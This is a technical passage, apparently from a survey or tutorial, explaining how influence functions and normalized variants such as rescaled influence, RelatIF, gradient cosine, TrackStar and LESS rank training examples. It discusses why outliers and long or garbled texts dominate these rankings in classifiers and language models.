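The influence function ranks the points correctly but underestimates the outlier's effect. The predicted change is 0.36 times the actual change, which equals one minus the leverage. As in the five-number example, the formula includes the outlier's contribution to the curvature, even though removing the outlier eliminates that contribution.

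### Misfit and low curvature

The effect of misfit is clearer in classifiers. In logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is (1 − p) times the length of its input, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. If the model assigns a correctly labeled image a probability of 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01. If the same image were mislabeled, p would be 0.01 and 1 − p would be 0.99, so the gradient would be 99 times as long. Koh and Liang cite this factor as the reason outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

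An example can also score high without an unusually large error if its gradient lies in a direction of low curvature. Suppose a linear regression has two weights and is fit to 100 examples. Of these, 98 have inputs (1, 0). The other two have inputs (0, 1), and one is labeled 0 and the other 1. The best value for the second weight is 0.5, which leaves each of these two examples with an error of 0.5.

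Suppose one of the 98 common examples also has an error of 0.5, so all three gradients have the same length. The curvature is 0.98 along the first weight and 0.02 along the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the common example's gradient by about 1 and the rare examples' gradients by 50. This difference reasonably reflects their importance. Deleting the common example barely changes the first weight because 97 others still determine it, whereas deleting a rare one leaves only one example to determine the second weight, which changes by 0.5.

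In this model, the rare examples affect only queries that use the second input, so low curvature alone doesn't make an example influential for every query. But in a neural network, most queries depend on most of the parameters, so a large shift in the parameters is likely to affect many queries at least slightly.

Leaving out either factor makes the scores less accurate. Koh and Liang tried this with a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for misfit, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images whose real influence was close to zero. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. But many harmful images were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

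### Rescaled influence functions

Dividing by one minus the leverage corrects the estimate here too, as it did in the five-number example. For the outlier, 0.288/0.36 is exactly 0.8. Rubinstein and Hopkins extend this correction to other models and to the removal of several examples at once.

Rescaled influence functions start from the Newton step, an older and more accurate approximation. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, the Newton step adds up their gradients and multiplies the sum by the inverse Hessian of the remaining examples, which requires a new matrix inversion for every set. A rescaled influence function computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results, so the same scores work for every possible removal.

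For logistic regression, an example with input x has leverage

h = p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x / n

where p is again the probability of the example's label. The rescaled score is the ordinary one divided by 1 − h, and computing h takes a single matrix-vector product. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is unsure. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so for the same input, the correction is smaller for a confidently misclassified example than for a borderline one.

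Adding up the effects of single removals ignores how examples interact. In the regression example, deleting both copies of (2, 2) lowers the slope by 0.376. The ordinary formula predicts 0.256. The rescaled formula predicts 0.305, which is still too low because the correction for each copy is calculated with the other still in the data. A Newton step that removes both copies together gives the exact change.

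Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regression models that sort images, emails and sound clips into two classes. The inputs for the images and sounds were features from pretrained networks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, choosing the examples at random, from clusters of similar examples, or from those with the highest influence scores. They then retrained the model and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. The rescaled scores were significantly more accurate on every dataset.

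The gap depends on the number of parameters per training example. In a linear model without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, as the four in the table's example add up to 1. The average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For 40,000 movie reviews with 512 features each, the average is 0.013, and the correction hardly matters. For 9,600 images of cats and dogs with 2,048 features, it is 0.21. When Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of movie reviews, the ordinary scores became less accurate, while the rescaled ones mostly stayed accurate. On a dataset with more features than images, the ordinary scores were accurate only with strong regularization, which adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

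Their theory is consistent with this. For linear regression with random inputs, n examples and d parameters, they show that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step as long as the number of removed examples is well below n/√d. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions applies only up to about n/d² removed examples. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, n/√d is about 212 examples and n/d² is far less than one.

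The correction can also change the ranking. If most examples have similar leverage, ordinary scores are too small by about the same factor, so their order stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this is why ordinary scores so often correlate with the results of retraining despite being too small. But suppose one example has a predicted effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.05, and another has a predicted effect of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.6. The corrected effects are 1.05 and 1.25, so the order reverses. Similarly, ordinary scores ranked sets of cat and dog images in the wrong order.

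In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled test image to the training data, such as a photograph of a car labeled "truck". The rescaled score predicted the effect of removing this poisoned example much better than the ordinary score, which usually underestimated the effect. However, they don't expect the method to be a secure defense against deliberate poisoning, and all their experiments used logistic regression. For a large neural network, the method still needs the inverse Hessian, which researchers can only approximate.

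The correction always increases a score, and the increase is largest for examples with high leverage. In the regression example, it raises the outlier's effect from 2.25 to 5.25 times that of a (2, 2) point. A more accurate estimate can therefore move outliers further up the ranking.

### The same examples for thousands of queries

Barshan and colleagues measured how often ordinary influence functions return the same training examples for different test images. They trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They found the training images with the highest positive scores for each of 10,000 test images, then counted the distinct images across all the lists and averaged the probabilities the model gave to those images' labels.

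| Model | Images listed per query | Distinct images in all lists | Mean probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 1 | 2,704 | 0.168 |
| Digits, logistic regression | 5 | 4,984 | 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 1 | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 5 | 4,869 | 0.511 |

The top-five lists for CIFAR-10 have 50,000 places in total, but only 4,869 different training images fill them, so each of these images appears in about ten lists on average. Choosing five of the 50,000 training images at random for every query would produce about 31,600 different ones.

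The digit classifier gets about 92% of test images right, but it gives the labels of its most influential training images an average probability of only 0.168, so it fits many of these images badly.

Training images that the model gets wrong can rank as the most helpful because their gradients are large. Consider a test image of a 7 and a badly written training 7 that the model takes for a 1. The training image's gradient pushes the model strongly toward answering 7, which helps with the test image. A neatly written 7 pushes in a more relevant direction, but its gradient is tiny because the model already fits it well. Barshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that predicts the language of a surname. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, the top examples were Russian names such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai" that the network misclassified as Japanese.

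Outliers and mislabeled examples score highly for many queries because their parameter shifts are large. An example's score is the length of the query's gradient, times the length of the example's parameter shift H⁻¹g(z), times the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so only the other two factors affect the ranking. If a typical example's shift has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, the product is 0.9. An outlier with a shift of length 50 needs a cosine of only 0.02 to score higher, and it can have that with many queries that are barely related to it.

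The problem also appears in newer vision models. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) tried using influence functions to explain image classifications and found the results disappointing. They attribute this to the same tendency to return badly fitted or atypical images for many different queries. They instead used the cosine between gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths.

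### Why language models suffer more

A language model's gradient for a training sequence is the sum of the gradients for each token. A few tokens that the model predicts badly can dominate that sum, even when the rest of the text is ordinary. Random characters in a web address are a typical example, since no model can predict them well.

Suppose a sequence has 512 tokens. The gradients of 500 of them have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, so their sum has length about √500, or 22. The other 12 tokens belong to a garbled string, and their gradients have length 5 and all point the same way, so their sum has length 60. These 12 tokens are about 2% of the sequence but account for 88% of its gradient's squared length. A search would return the sequence mainly because of the garbled string.

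We can see where a score comes from by splitting it up by token. Each layer's gradient is a sum of terms d aᵀ, one for each token. If R is the layer's part of the solved query, arranged as a matrix, the contribution of token t is

sₜ = dₜᵀ R aₜ

The full influence score is the sum of these contributions over all tokens and layers. Liu and colleagues showed this with EK-FAC, K-FAC and plain gradient dot products on a 410-million-parameter model.

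Grosse and colleagues point out that the model has to predict each token and then uses it as context for the tokens that follow. The derivative dₜ covers the loss on those later tokens as well, so a token's contribution may be high because of a difficult word further on.

Choe and colleagues searched a billion tokens of web text with three language models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary influence functions frequently ranked outliers with large gradients as the most valuable data. They describe this problem as particularly severe for language models and attribute its severity to the sum over tokens. To reduce the problem, they divided each score by a measure of the training example's self-influence.

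Such a division can't help when the unusual tokens are in the query. Choe and colleagues gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model the opening words of a sentence about the American healthcare system, and its answer began normally but ended with a random web address. The second- and third-ranked training texts were long blocks of image addresses, with nothing about healthcare. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address in the answer dominated the query's gradient. If so, the search correctly found text that helps the model produce web addresses, but a user would have wanted to know which texts influenced the rest of the answer. One remedy would be to compute the query's gradient only for the words of interest.

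They offer other explanations for the poor matches, which were most common with this model. The weaker model's answers were sometimes incoherent, so their gradients may have carried little information. The billion tokens may not have included closely related text. A model that is still learning from low-quality data may also be picking up patterns, such as random email addresses, that look useless to a person but reduce the loss.

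The sum of token gradients can also hide the relevant tokens. Suppose that only three tokens in a 500-token sequence relate to the query and that their gradients match the query's direction perfectly. If all 500 gradients have length 1 and the other 497 point in unrelated directions, the cosine between the sequence's gradient and the query's is only about 0.13. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports a similar case in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from responses it generated itself. The gradient of a whole response didn't reveal which responses had taught the model a particular behavior. But in all three training runs, the gradient of the single token that triggers the behavior had a positive cosine, between 0.114 and 0.295, with one of the two target directions tested. With the other target, the cosine was near zero or negative. The paper suggests that the few relevant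 tokens are lost among the many others in a long response, where fluency and gradient size dominate.

Researchers still guard against large gradients. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, normalizes its scores so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) mentions the weakness when discussing influence-based payments to data owners. If payments were based on the raw scores, a text might earn more for containing strings that the model predicts badly.

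### When the outlier really does change the model most

When a strange example tops the list, the ranking may be correct. In the regression example, removing the outlier changes the slope more than five times as much as removing any other point, so any accurate measure of the effect of removal would rank it first.

Retraining confirms this for simple models. Koh and Liang compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining on handwritten digits and found a close match for the 500 training images with the largest scores in magnitude, the part of the ranking where outliers collect. Barshan and colleagues found that deleting the top-ranked image from their digit classifier's training set moved the model's parameters about ten times as far as deleting the image chosen by RelatIF, their method of dividing out an example's overall effect.

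An unusual example can also be the one the user needs. Bacha and George construct a linear regression in which only one training example has a nonzero second input, so the model can learn what that input does only from that example. They show that the whole prediction comes from this example when the query's only nonzero input is the second. A method that penalized unusual examples too heavily would miss the only relevant one.

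### When the estimate is wrong

An outlier can also rank too high because of an error in the calculation. Where the true curvature is 0.01, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 100. If the curvature is estimated as 0.005, the factor becomes 200, which doubles that direction's contribution to the score. The same error of 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 1 changes the contribution by only about half a percent. Schioppa and colleagues showed in their analysis of noise in the Hessian that flat directions are the hardest to estimate. An unusual gradient may lie largely in these directions, and noise alone can then put its example at the top of the list.

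Damping limits this error. With λ = 0.1, the same mistake raises the factor by only 5%, from 9.1 to 9.5. But damping also shrinks the real effect of rare examples, which lies in the same flat directions.

Ordinary influence scores underestimate the effect of examples with high leverage, an error that Rubinstein and Hopkins correct. Their correction works well in logistic regression, so overestimation is unlikely to be the main reason that outliers rank so high there. This is less clear for neural networks, where influence scores often agree poorly with retraining and large gradients don't always explain why the same examples appear for every query.

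Retraining the model without a suspicious example is the most direct check of its score. If the query's loss changes by roughly the predicted amount, the score is right, even if the example looks odd.

### When the user wanted an explanation

Even a correct score may be a poor answer to the user's question. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may want to see where the model learned the relevant fact or pattern, not which example's removal would change the answer most.

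In the regression example, the line predicts 0.6 for an input of 3. The outlier explains why this prediction is so low, because it pulled the slope down from 1, while the model learned that y increases with x at all from the other three points. Each point has the same score for both questions, and the sign of the score distinguishes the points that raised the slope from the one that lowered it.

Barshan and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the user. Someone debugging a model may want a list of badly fitted examples, since some of them could be labeling mistakes. But someone deciding whether to trust a prediction learns little from a misclassified image that also appears as the explanation for many unrelated predictions. Barshan and colleagues believe such a user would find more specific examples more intuitive, but they didn't test this with a user study.

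Even a relevant example may have a high score for an unexpected reason. Bacha and George trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such mistake, the gradient cosine ranked a training image of a sheep with the square as most influential. A map of the pixels that affected the score highlighted mainly the square, although the image alone would suggest that the animal mattered.

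The same ambiguity arises with text. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether the training examples with the highest scores actually have the property the researcher is asking about. A training text might score highly because it shares some other feature with the query that tends to occur with that property. The paper finds that the top examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property itself. The property, the size of the model and the method used to approximate the influence function all affect how many examples have it and how the others are related to the query.

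## Dividing out the size of an example's effect

Barshan and colleagues propose RelatIF to keep outliers from ranking high for many unrelated queries. It divides each influence score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model, so an example ranks high only if it changes the query's loss a lot relative to how much it changes the model. One version measures the overall effect by the change in the parameters, and the other by the change in the losses.

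### Limiting the change in the parameters

Suppose we can change the weight of one training example, but only enough to move the parameters by a small distance δ. We want to find the example whose reweighting can change the query's loss the most within that limit.

Changing the weight of z by ε moves the parameters by −ε · H⁻¹g(z) and changes the query's loss by −ε · I(z, q). The limit on the distance is therefore

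|ε| · ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖ ≤ δ

The loss changes most when |ε| is as large as the limit allows, which is δ / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. The size of the change is then

δ · |I(z, q)| / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖

Since δ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking. Leaving it out and keeping the sign of the score gives what Barshan and colleagues call θ-relative influence:

I(z, q) / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖

If the same weight change moves the parameters 50 times as far for an outlier as for a typical example, the outlier gets a fiftieth of the typical example's weight change, so both examples move the parameters equally far.

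Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by cosine similarity. Dividing the ordinary score by the length of the shift leaves the cosine times the query's gradient length, and that gradient length is the same for every training example. The earlier outlier with a long shift and a cosine of 0.02 therefore no longer ranks above the typical example with a cosine of 0.9.

### Limiting the change in the losses

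The distance the parameters move is a crude measure of change, because a long move along a flat direction may barely affect the model's predictions. The other version of RelatIF instead limits the squared change in the loss, averaged over the training inputs with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The derivation therefore uses the Fisher matrix F in place of the Hessian.

Changing the weight of z by ε changes the loss on another example z′ by −ε · g(z′)ᵀF⁻¹g(z). The average of the square is

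ε² · g(z)ᵀF⁻¹ E[g(z′)g(z′)ᵀ] F⁻¹g(z)

The expectation in the middle is the definition of F, so it cancels one of the two inverses. This leaves ε² · g(z)ᵀF⁻¹g(z), which is ε² times the self-influence of z. Keeping the average below δ² means that |ε| can be at most δ / √I(z, z), and the ℓ-relative influence is

I(z, q) / √I(z, z)

Barshan and colleagues show that this limit is equivalent to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities shift.

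This score is also a cosine similarity, but between transformed gradients. If we multiply both gradients by F^(−1/2), the inverse square root of F, their dot product is the influence score, and the length of the transformed training gradient is √I(z, z). Dividing the influence score by this length leaves the cosine times a factor that depends only on the query.

The θ-relative and ℓ-relative scores treat flat directions differently. Suppose the curvature is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). The ordinary score is 1 for a training gradient of (1, 0), along the sharp direction, and 100 for a training gradient of (0, 1), along the flat direction. The θ-relative scores are both 1, because the division cancels the whole effect of the low curvature. The ℓ-relative scores are 1 and 10, so some of the effect remains. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized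 influence, a baseline in *FrED* (2026), divides by the length of the training gradient itself. Both gradients here have length 1, so the scores would stay at 1 and 100.

### Two queries and one outlier

RelatIF's effect on a ranking is easiest to see when the Hessian is the identity matrix, because both versions then divide the influence by the length of the training gradient. For example, two queries might have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), two typical training examples (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), and an outlier (2, 6).

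| Training gradient | Ordinary score, query (1, 0) | Ordinary score, query (0, 1) | Normalized score, query (1, 0) | Normalized score, query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 6) | 2 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The ordinary scores rank the outlier first for both queries. The outlier's gradient has a length of 6.32, and dividing its scores by that length puts a typical example first for each query.

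The outlier is still a close second for the query (0, 1), because its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's. If the typical example's gradient were 20 degrees away from the query's, the cosine between them would be 0.94 and the outlier would rank first again. RelatIF therefore removes the advantage of a long gradient without excluding unusual examples. In Bacha and George's regression, only one training example has a nonzero second input, and it would still rank first for a query that uses only that input.

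In logistic regression with two classes, normalizing completely cancels the effect of misfit. The factor 1 − p, which makes the gradients of badly fitted examples long, appears in both the score and the divisor. A mislabeled image and a correctly labeled copy of it would therefore get scores of the same size with opposite signs.

### More distinct and more typical examples

Barshan and colleagues ran RelatIF on the same digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers they had used to test ordinary influence functions, and again listed the most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images.

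| Model | Version of RelatIF | Distinct images, one per query | Distinct images, five per query | Mean probability of their labels, five per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | θ-relative | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.922 |
| Digits, logistic regression | ℓ-relative | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | θ-relative | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | ℓ-relative | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

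With five images per query, ordinary influence functions returned fewer than 5,000 distinct images for either model. RelatIF returned more than five times as many, and the models fit most of them well.

These figures show that RelatIF avoids badly fitted images that appear in many lists, but they don't show that the images it selects are relevant, since choosing training images at random would give even more variety. The higher probabilities also result partly from the method itself, because the division removes the advantage that a high loss gives an example.

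The individual results are better evidence of relevance. For the surname "Vasyukov", ordinary influence functions returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, while RelatIF's top results were "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Tzarakov". For a photograph of a red truck that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified as a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shade and shape.

RelatIF does more than find the images with the most similar pixels. On CIFAR-10, only 2.6% to 5.6% of the images it listed were also among the query's nearest neighbors, the training images with the smallest pixel differences from the query. The overlap was 26% to 35% for the digit classifier, which works directly on pixels.

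### Retraining without the top example

Barshan and colleagues also tested whether removing the training examples RelatIF ranks highest changes the model's prediction for the query. For each of 100 random test digits, they deleted the top-ranked training image, retrained the logistic regression model with the same random seed, and measured the changes.

| Method used to choose the image | Rise in the query's loss | Distance the parameters moved | Total change in training losses |
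|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes. Deleting the image with the highest θ-relative influence affected the query 79% as much as deleting the image with the highest ordinary score, but moved the parameters only about a tenth as far. The 0.0022 difference in the effect on the query is smaller than the standard error of either average (0.0023 and 0.0027), so it may be due to chance.

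For this model, normalizing reduces the effect on the query only slightly and avoids most of the effect on everything else. The nearest neighbor also had little effect on the rest of the model, but it affected the query only about half as much as RelatIF's choice did. Logistic regression is a favorable case, because influence scores predict its retraining results well. Barshan and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the CIFAR-10 network.

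### The computing cost of the divisor

Normalizing undoes one of the main savings in computing influence scores. Ordinary scores require only one iterative solve per query, but RelatIF's divisor contains H⁻¹g(z), which requires a separate solve for each training example. In the earlier example with 1.95 million sequences and 2,000 LiSSA steps per solve, the number of matrix-vector products would rise from 2,000 back to 3.9 billion.

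But the divisor doesn't depend on the query, so it only has to be computed once for each example. Barshan and colleagues computed all the divisors in advance using K-FAC-based approximations to the Hessian, and could then solve one linear system per query as before. Schioppa and colleagues note that storing H⁻¹g(z) for every training example similarly makes queries fast but shifts the computation to building the index.

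With EK-FAC, computing the divisor takes moderate extra work because it requires rotating each training example's vectors a and d into EK-FAC's directions. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the rotation takes about 285 million multiplications per token, compared with about 200 million for the layer's usual forward and backward pass. A search that computes the divisors would take a little more than twice as long on such a layer.

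Normalizing adds little computation when projected gradients are already stored, because the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly and the length of a stored vector is quick to compute. The divisors for 1.95 million sequences would fill about 8 MB, compared with 3.5 TB for LoGra's index. An ordinary random projection to 4,096 numbers typically changes a gradient's length by only about 1%.

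TrackStar needs no separate divisors because it scales every vector to unit length. But its curvature matrix depends partly on the queries, so for a new kind of query, a researcher would have to compute a new matrix and rescale the 87 TB index. The model wouldn't have to process the passages again.

### Gradient cosine

The simplest normalized score ignores curvature altogether:

cos(g(q), g(z)) = g(q) · g(z) / (‖g(q)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

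Both versions of RelatIF rank examples by gradient cosine when the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix, and they approach this ranking as damping increases.

Bacha and George give another way to arrive at a score of this kind. Suppose we want to lower the loss on a training example by a small amount ε. The shortest step that does so is −ε · g(z)/‖g(z)‖², which changes the query's loss by

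−ε · g(q) · g(z) / ‖g(z)‖²

This expression divides by the squared length, so it favors examples with short gradients. In the example with two queries, the typical example would score 3.33 for the query (1, 0) and the outlier 0.05. Dividing by each gradient's length once gives the cosine, which doesn't depend on gradient length.

They chose gradient cosine for image classifiers partly because it avoids inverting a Hessian. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Hanawa and colleagues, in which gradient cosine did best on three basic requirements for explanations based on similar examples. The requirements are that the scores change when the model's parameters are randomized, that the top training example belongs to the query's class, and that it also belongs to the query's subclass when the class contains several. These requirements concern whether an explanation makes sense to a person, not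 whether deleting the example would change the prediction.

### Unit-length gradients in TrackStar

Chang and colleagues describe TrackStar's scaling to unit length as equivalent to ℓ-relative influence. They tested the effect of the scaling by leaving it out of two searches, one of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and one of the whole C4 pretraining set.

| Search | Score | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the probability of the answer |
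|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35 points |
| Wikipedia sentences | Cosine | 0.266 | 0.65 points |
| C4 | Dot product | 0.003 | 0.04 points |
| C4 | Cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 points |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

The last column shows the results of the tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on each retrieved text. Unlike the Wikipedia scores in the table, the C4 scores all include the correction for each parameter's typical gradient size.

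Scaling to unit length made by far the largest difference on C4. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages because TrackStar sums the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, which tends to give long passages large gradients. The dot product did less badly on Wikipedia, possibly because the candidates there were single sentences, which vary less in length.

Chang and colleagues call the improvement in the last column surprising. RelatIF's derivation penalizes examples that change the model a lot, but the tail-patch test does not, so an example with a large overall effect could still do well on it. They conclude that normalizing removes noise from the scores. The optimizer may also contribute, because they trained with Adafactor, which normally caps the size of each update and so gives a long gradient less of an advantage in the test.

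Normalizing didn't remove all the irrelevant results. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics. For a prompt that the model wrongly completed with "English", one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was only available in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements in one passage can add up to a high score.

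### Cosine selection in LESS

Long texts tend to have larger gradients, and so rank as more influential, when the loss is summed over tokens, while short texts do when it is averaged. If each token's gradient has length 1 and the gradients are orthogonal, a one-token text has a gradient of length 1 under either loss, but a 100-token text has a gradient of length 10 under the sum and 0.1 under the average.

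Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, ran into the problem with averages. LESS selects data for fine-tuning a language model on a particular task, given a few examples of that task. It uses the average loss over an answer's tokens, and with a plain dot product it strongly favored short answers. Models trained on the resulting selections did markedly worse, so Xia and colleagues replaced the dot product with a cosine:

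LESS(z, q) = η₁ cos(g₁(q), u₁(z)) + … + ηₖ cos(gₖ(q), uₖ(z))

This resembles TracIn's sum over checkpoints, with ηᵢ as the average step size around checkpoint i. The vector uᵢ(z) is the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make after seeing z.

LESS gets its checkpoints by training small LoRA adapters on a random 5% of the data for four epochs. It then computes each example's update at all four checkpoints, compresses each update to 8,192 numbers and stores it. Computing these vectors for 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100, and they fill 17.7 GB. Selecting data for a new task then takes less than a minute.

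Xia and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on the 5% of the pool that LESS ranked highest, and tested them on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TydiQA (questions about passages, in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). When LESS used the gradients of the model it was selecting data for, its selections beat a random 5% in all nine comparisons and the whole pool in five. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 50.2 on MMLU with LESS, 46.5 with random data and 51.6 with the whole pool.

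The choice of normalization can change which examples rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients, along with nine other kinds of score, on seven fine-tuned language models. The gradient-based methods mostly agreed on which training documents resemble each other, but their rankings for a given query agreed only moderately.

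### Normalized scores no longer estimate the effect of removal

Unlike an ordinary influence score, a normalized one doesn't indicate how much the query's loss would rise without the example. In the example with two queries, deleting the outlier should change the loss on the query (0, 1) about 20 times as much as deleting the typical example (0, 0.3). But the outlier's normalized score is 0.95, slightly lower than the typical example's score of 1.

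RelatIF gives each example a different change in weight. The typical example would need a change about 21 times as large as the outlier's to move the parameters as far. Deleting any example changes its weight by the same amount, 1/n, so RelatIF compares changes that deletion can't produce.

With a single parameter, normalizing removes all information about the size of an example's effect. In the regression line with one outlier, deleting a point can only raise or lower the parameter, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1. For the query (3, 3), the θ-relative influence is 7.2 for each of the three ordinary points and −7.2 for the outlier, even though deleting the outlier would move the line more than five times as far as deleting any other point.

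In logistic regression, normalizing also cancels the misfit factor, although Koh and Liang found that accurate estimates require this factor. A low loss can mean that an example is typical, or that the model would fit it just as well without training on it.

Researchers disagree about whether unusual examples should even count for less. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a training example by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without it. According to the paper, this score gives more weight to examples the model is very uncertain about, while cosine similarity gives them less.

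### Short texts and diluted evidence

Dividing by the gradient's length can also give short texts too much weight. Suppose one token in a text gives the query's answer, and its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. If the other tokens' gradients have the same length as that one and point in unrelated directions, the cosine is 1/√T for a text of T tokens, or 0.45 for five tokens and 0.045 for 500. A plain dot product with summed gradients would give both texts the same score. *Under the Influence* found this effect in searches for facts, where 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

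Normalizing rescales the whole gradient, so when only a few tokens in a long text are relevant, they remain as small a part of the gradient as before. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught it each fact. In one task, the model learned made-up functions that always return the same value. Most gradient-based methods, including gradient cosine and TrackStar, found less than 35% of the right documents.

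Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that works on each token separately. They replace the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The usual gradient is (1 − p) times the new one, so the change removes the misfit factor from each token's gradient instead of rescaling their sum. They then average the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On one version of the task, a gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss raised this to 35%, using only the top ten tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

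### Form over content

If a score ignores the length of a gradient, its usefulness depends on what the gradient's direction represents. Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds examples requiring the same kind of reasoning as the target task. For a Bengali question about a passage, for instance, LESS selected an English example that also asked a question about a passage. Word matching and a comparison of the model's internal representations both selected Bengali examples of unrelated tasks.

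Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, suggest that the format of the answer explains more. They took questions from five benchmarks and wrote each in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, choices among four options, and JSON, a structured data format. The resulting 35 datasets let them vary the task and the format independently. They computed the cosine between the gradients of examples from different datasets, using only the loss on the answer.

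Single examples have noisy gradients, so Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between two datasets by the typical cosine within them. If the average cosine is 0.04 between the datasets and 0.1 within each, the corrected value is 0.4.

Pairs of datasets with the same class of format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Pairs with the same questions in different classes of format had a cosine of about zero, no higher than pairs that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and was already present in the earliest pretraining checkpoints.

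The pool contained no examples from the three target benchmarks, but each selection LESS made from it favored the target's answer format. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA.

LESS's selections may still be useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on the right format often improves benchmark scores, and they question only the explanation for LESS's results. The experiment covers only English question answering, with JSON as the only structured format. It also uses plain cosine similarity between gradients, so the effect may be weaker in TrackStar, whose curvature matrix gives less weight to features that all the queries share.

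A high cosine between two fine-tuning examples may mean only that their answers look alike, so a researcher who wants to know where a model learned a skill would have to vary the format. Normalizing doesn't cause this problem, since a raw dot product depends on the same directions.

### Different rankings for explanation and debugging

The main defense of normalized scores is that they measure something different from ordinary scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions estimate what would happen if an example were missing, and they raise the scores of outliers. RelatIF lowers those scores, but it is meant to find examples whose effect is specific to the query, so both methods can be right.

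RelatIF is more useful for judging a single prediction. Barshan and colleagues describe a test image that their network classified as a bird while also giving "plane" a high probability. They used RelatIF to find the most relevant training images for each label, and the comparison suggested that the image showed a plane.

Barshan and colleagues expect that someone debugging a flawed dataset would want to see both rankings. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) also recommends ordinary influence functions for judging a model's reliability, because they reveal outliers in the training data. Providing both rankings takes little extra work if the index stores each example's divisor separately from its gradient.

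Some researchers use one method to find similar documents and another to estimate the effect of removing a document. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models, uses TrackStar to find which of 72 documents have gradients most similar to a query's. For removal, it uses MAGIC, which traces each document's effect on the query's loss back through the entire fine-tuning run.

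## Examples that rank high for every query

Dividing an example's score by the length of its gradient keeps badly fitted examples from ranking high for unrelated queries. But an example whose gradient has an ordinary length can still rank high for every query if that gradient points in a direction that all the queries share. Normalizing doesn't help in this case because the gradient's cosine with each query is high. Researchers call the part of a score that is the same for all queries global influence.

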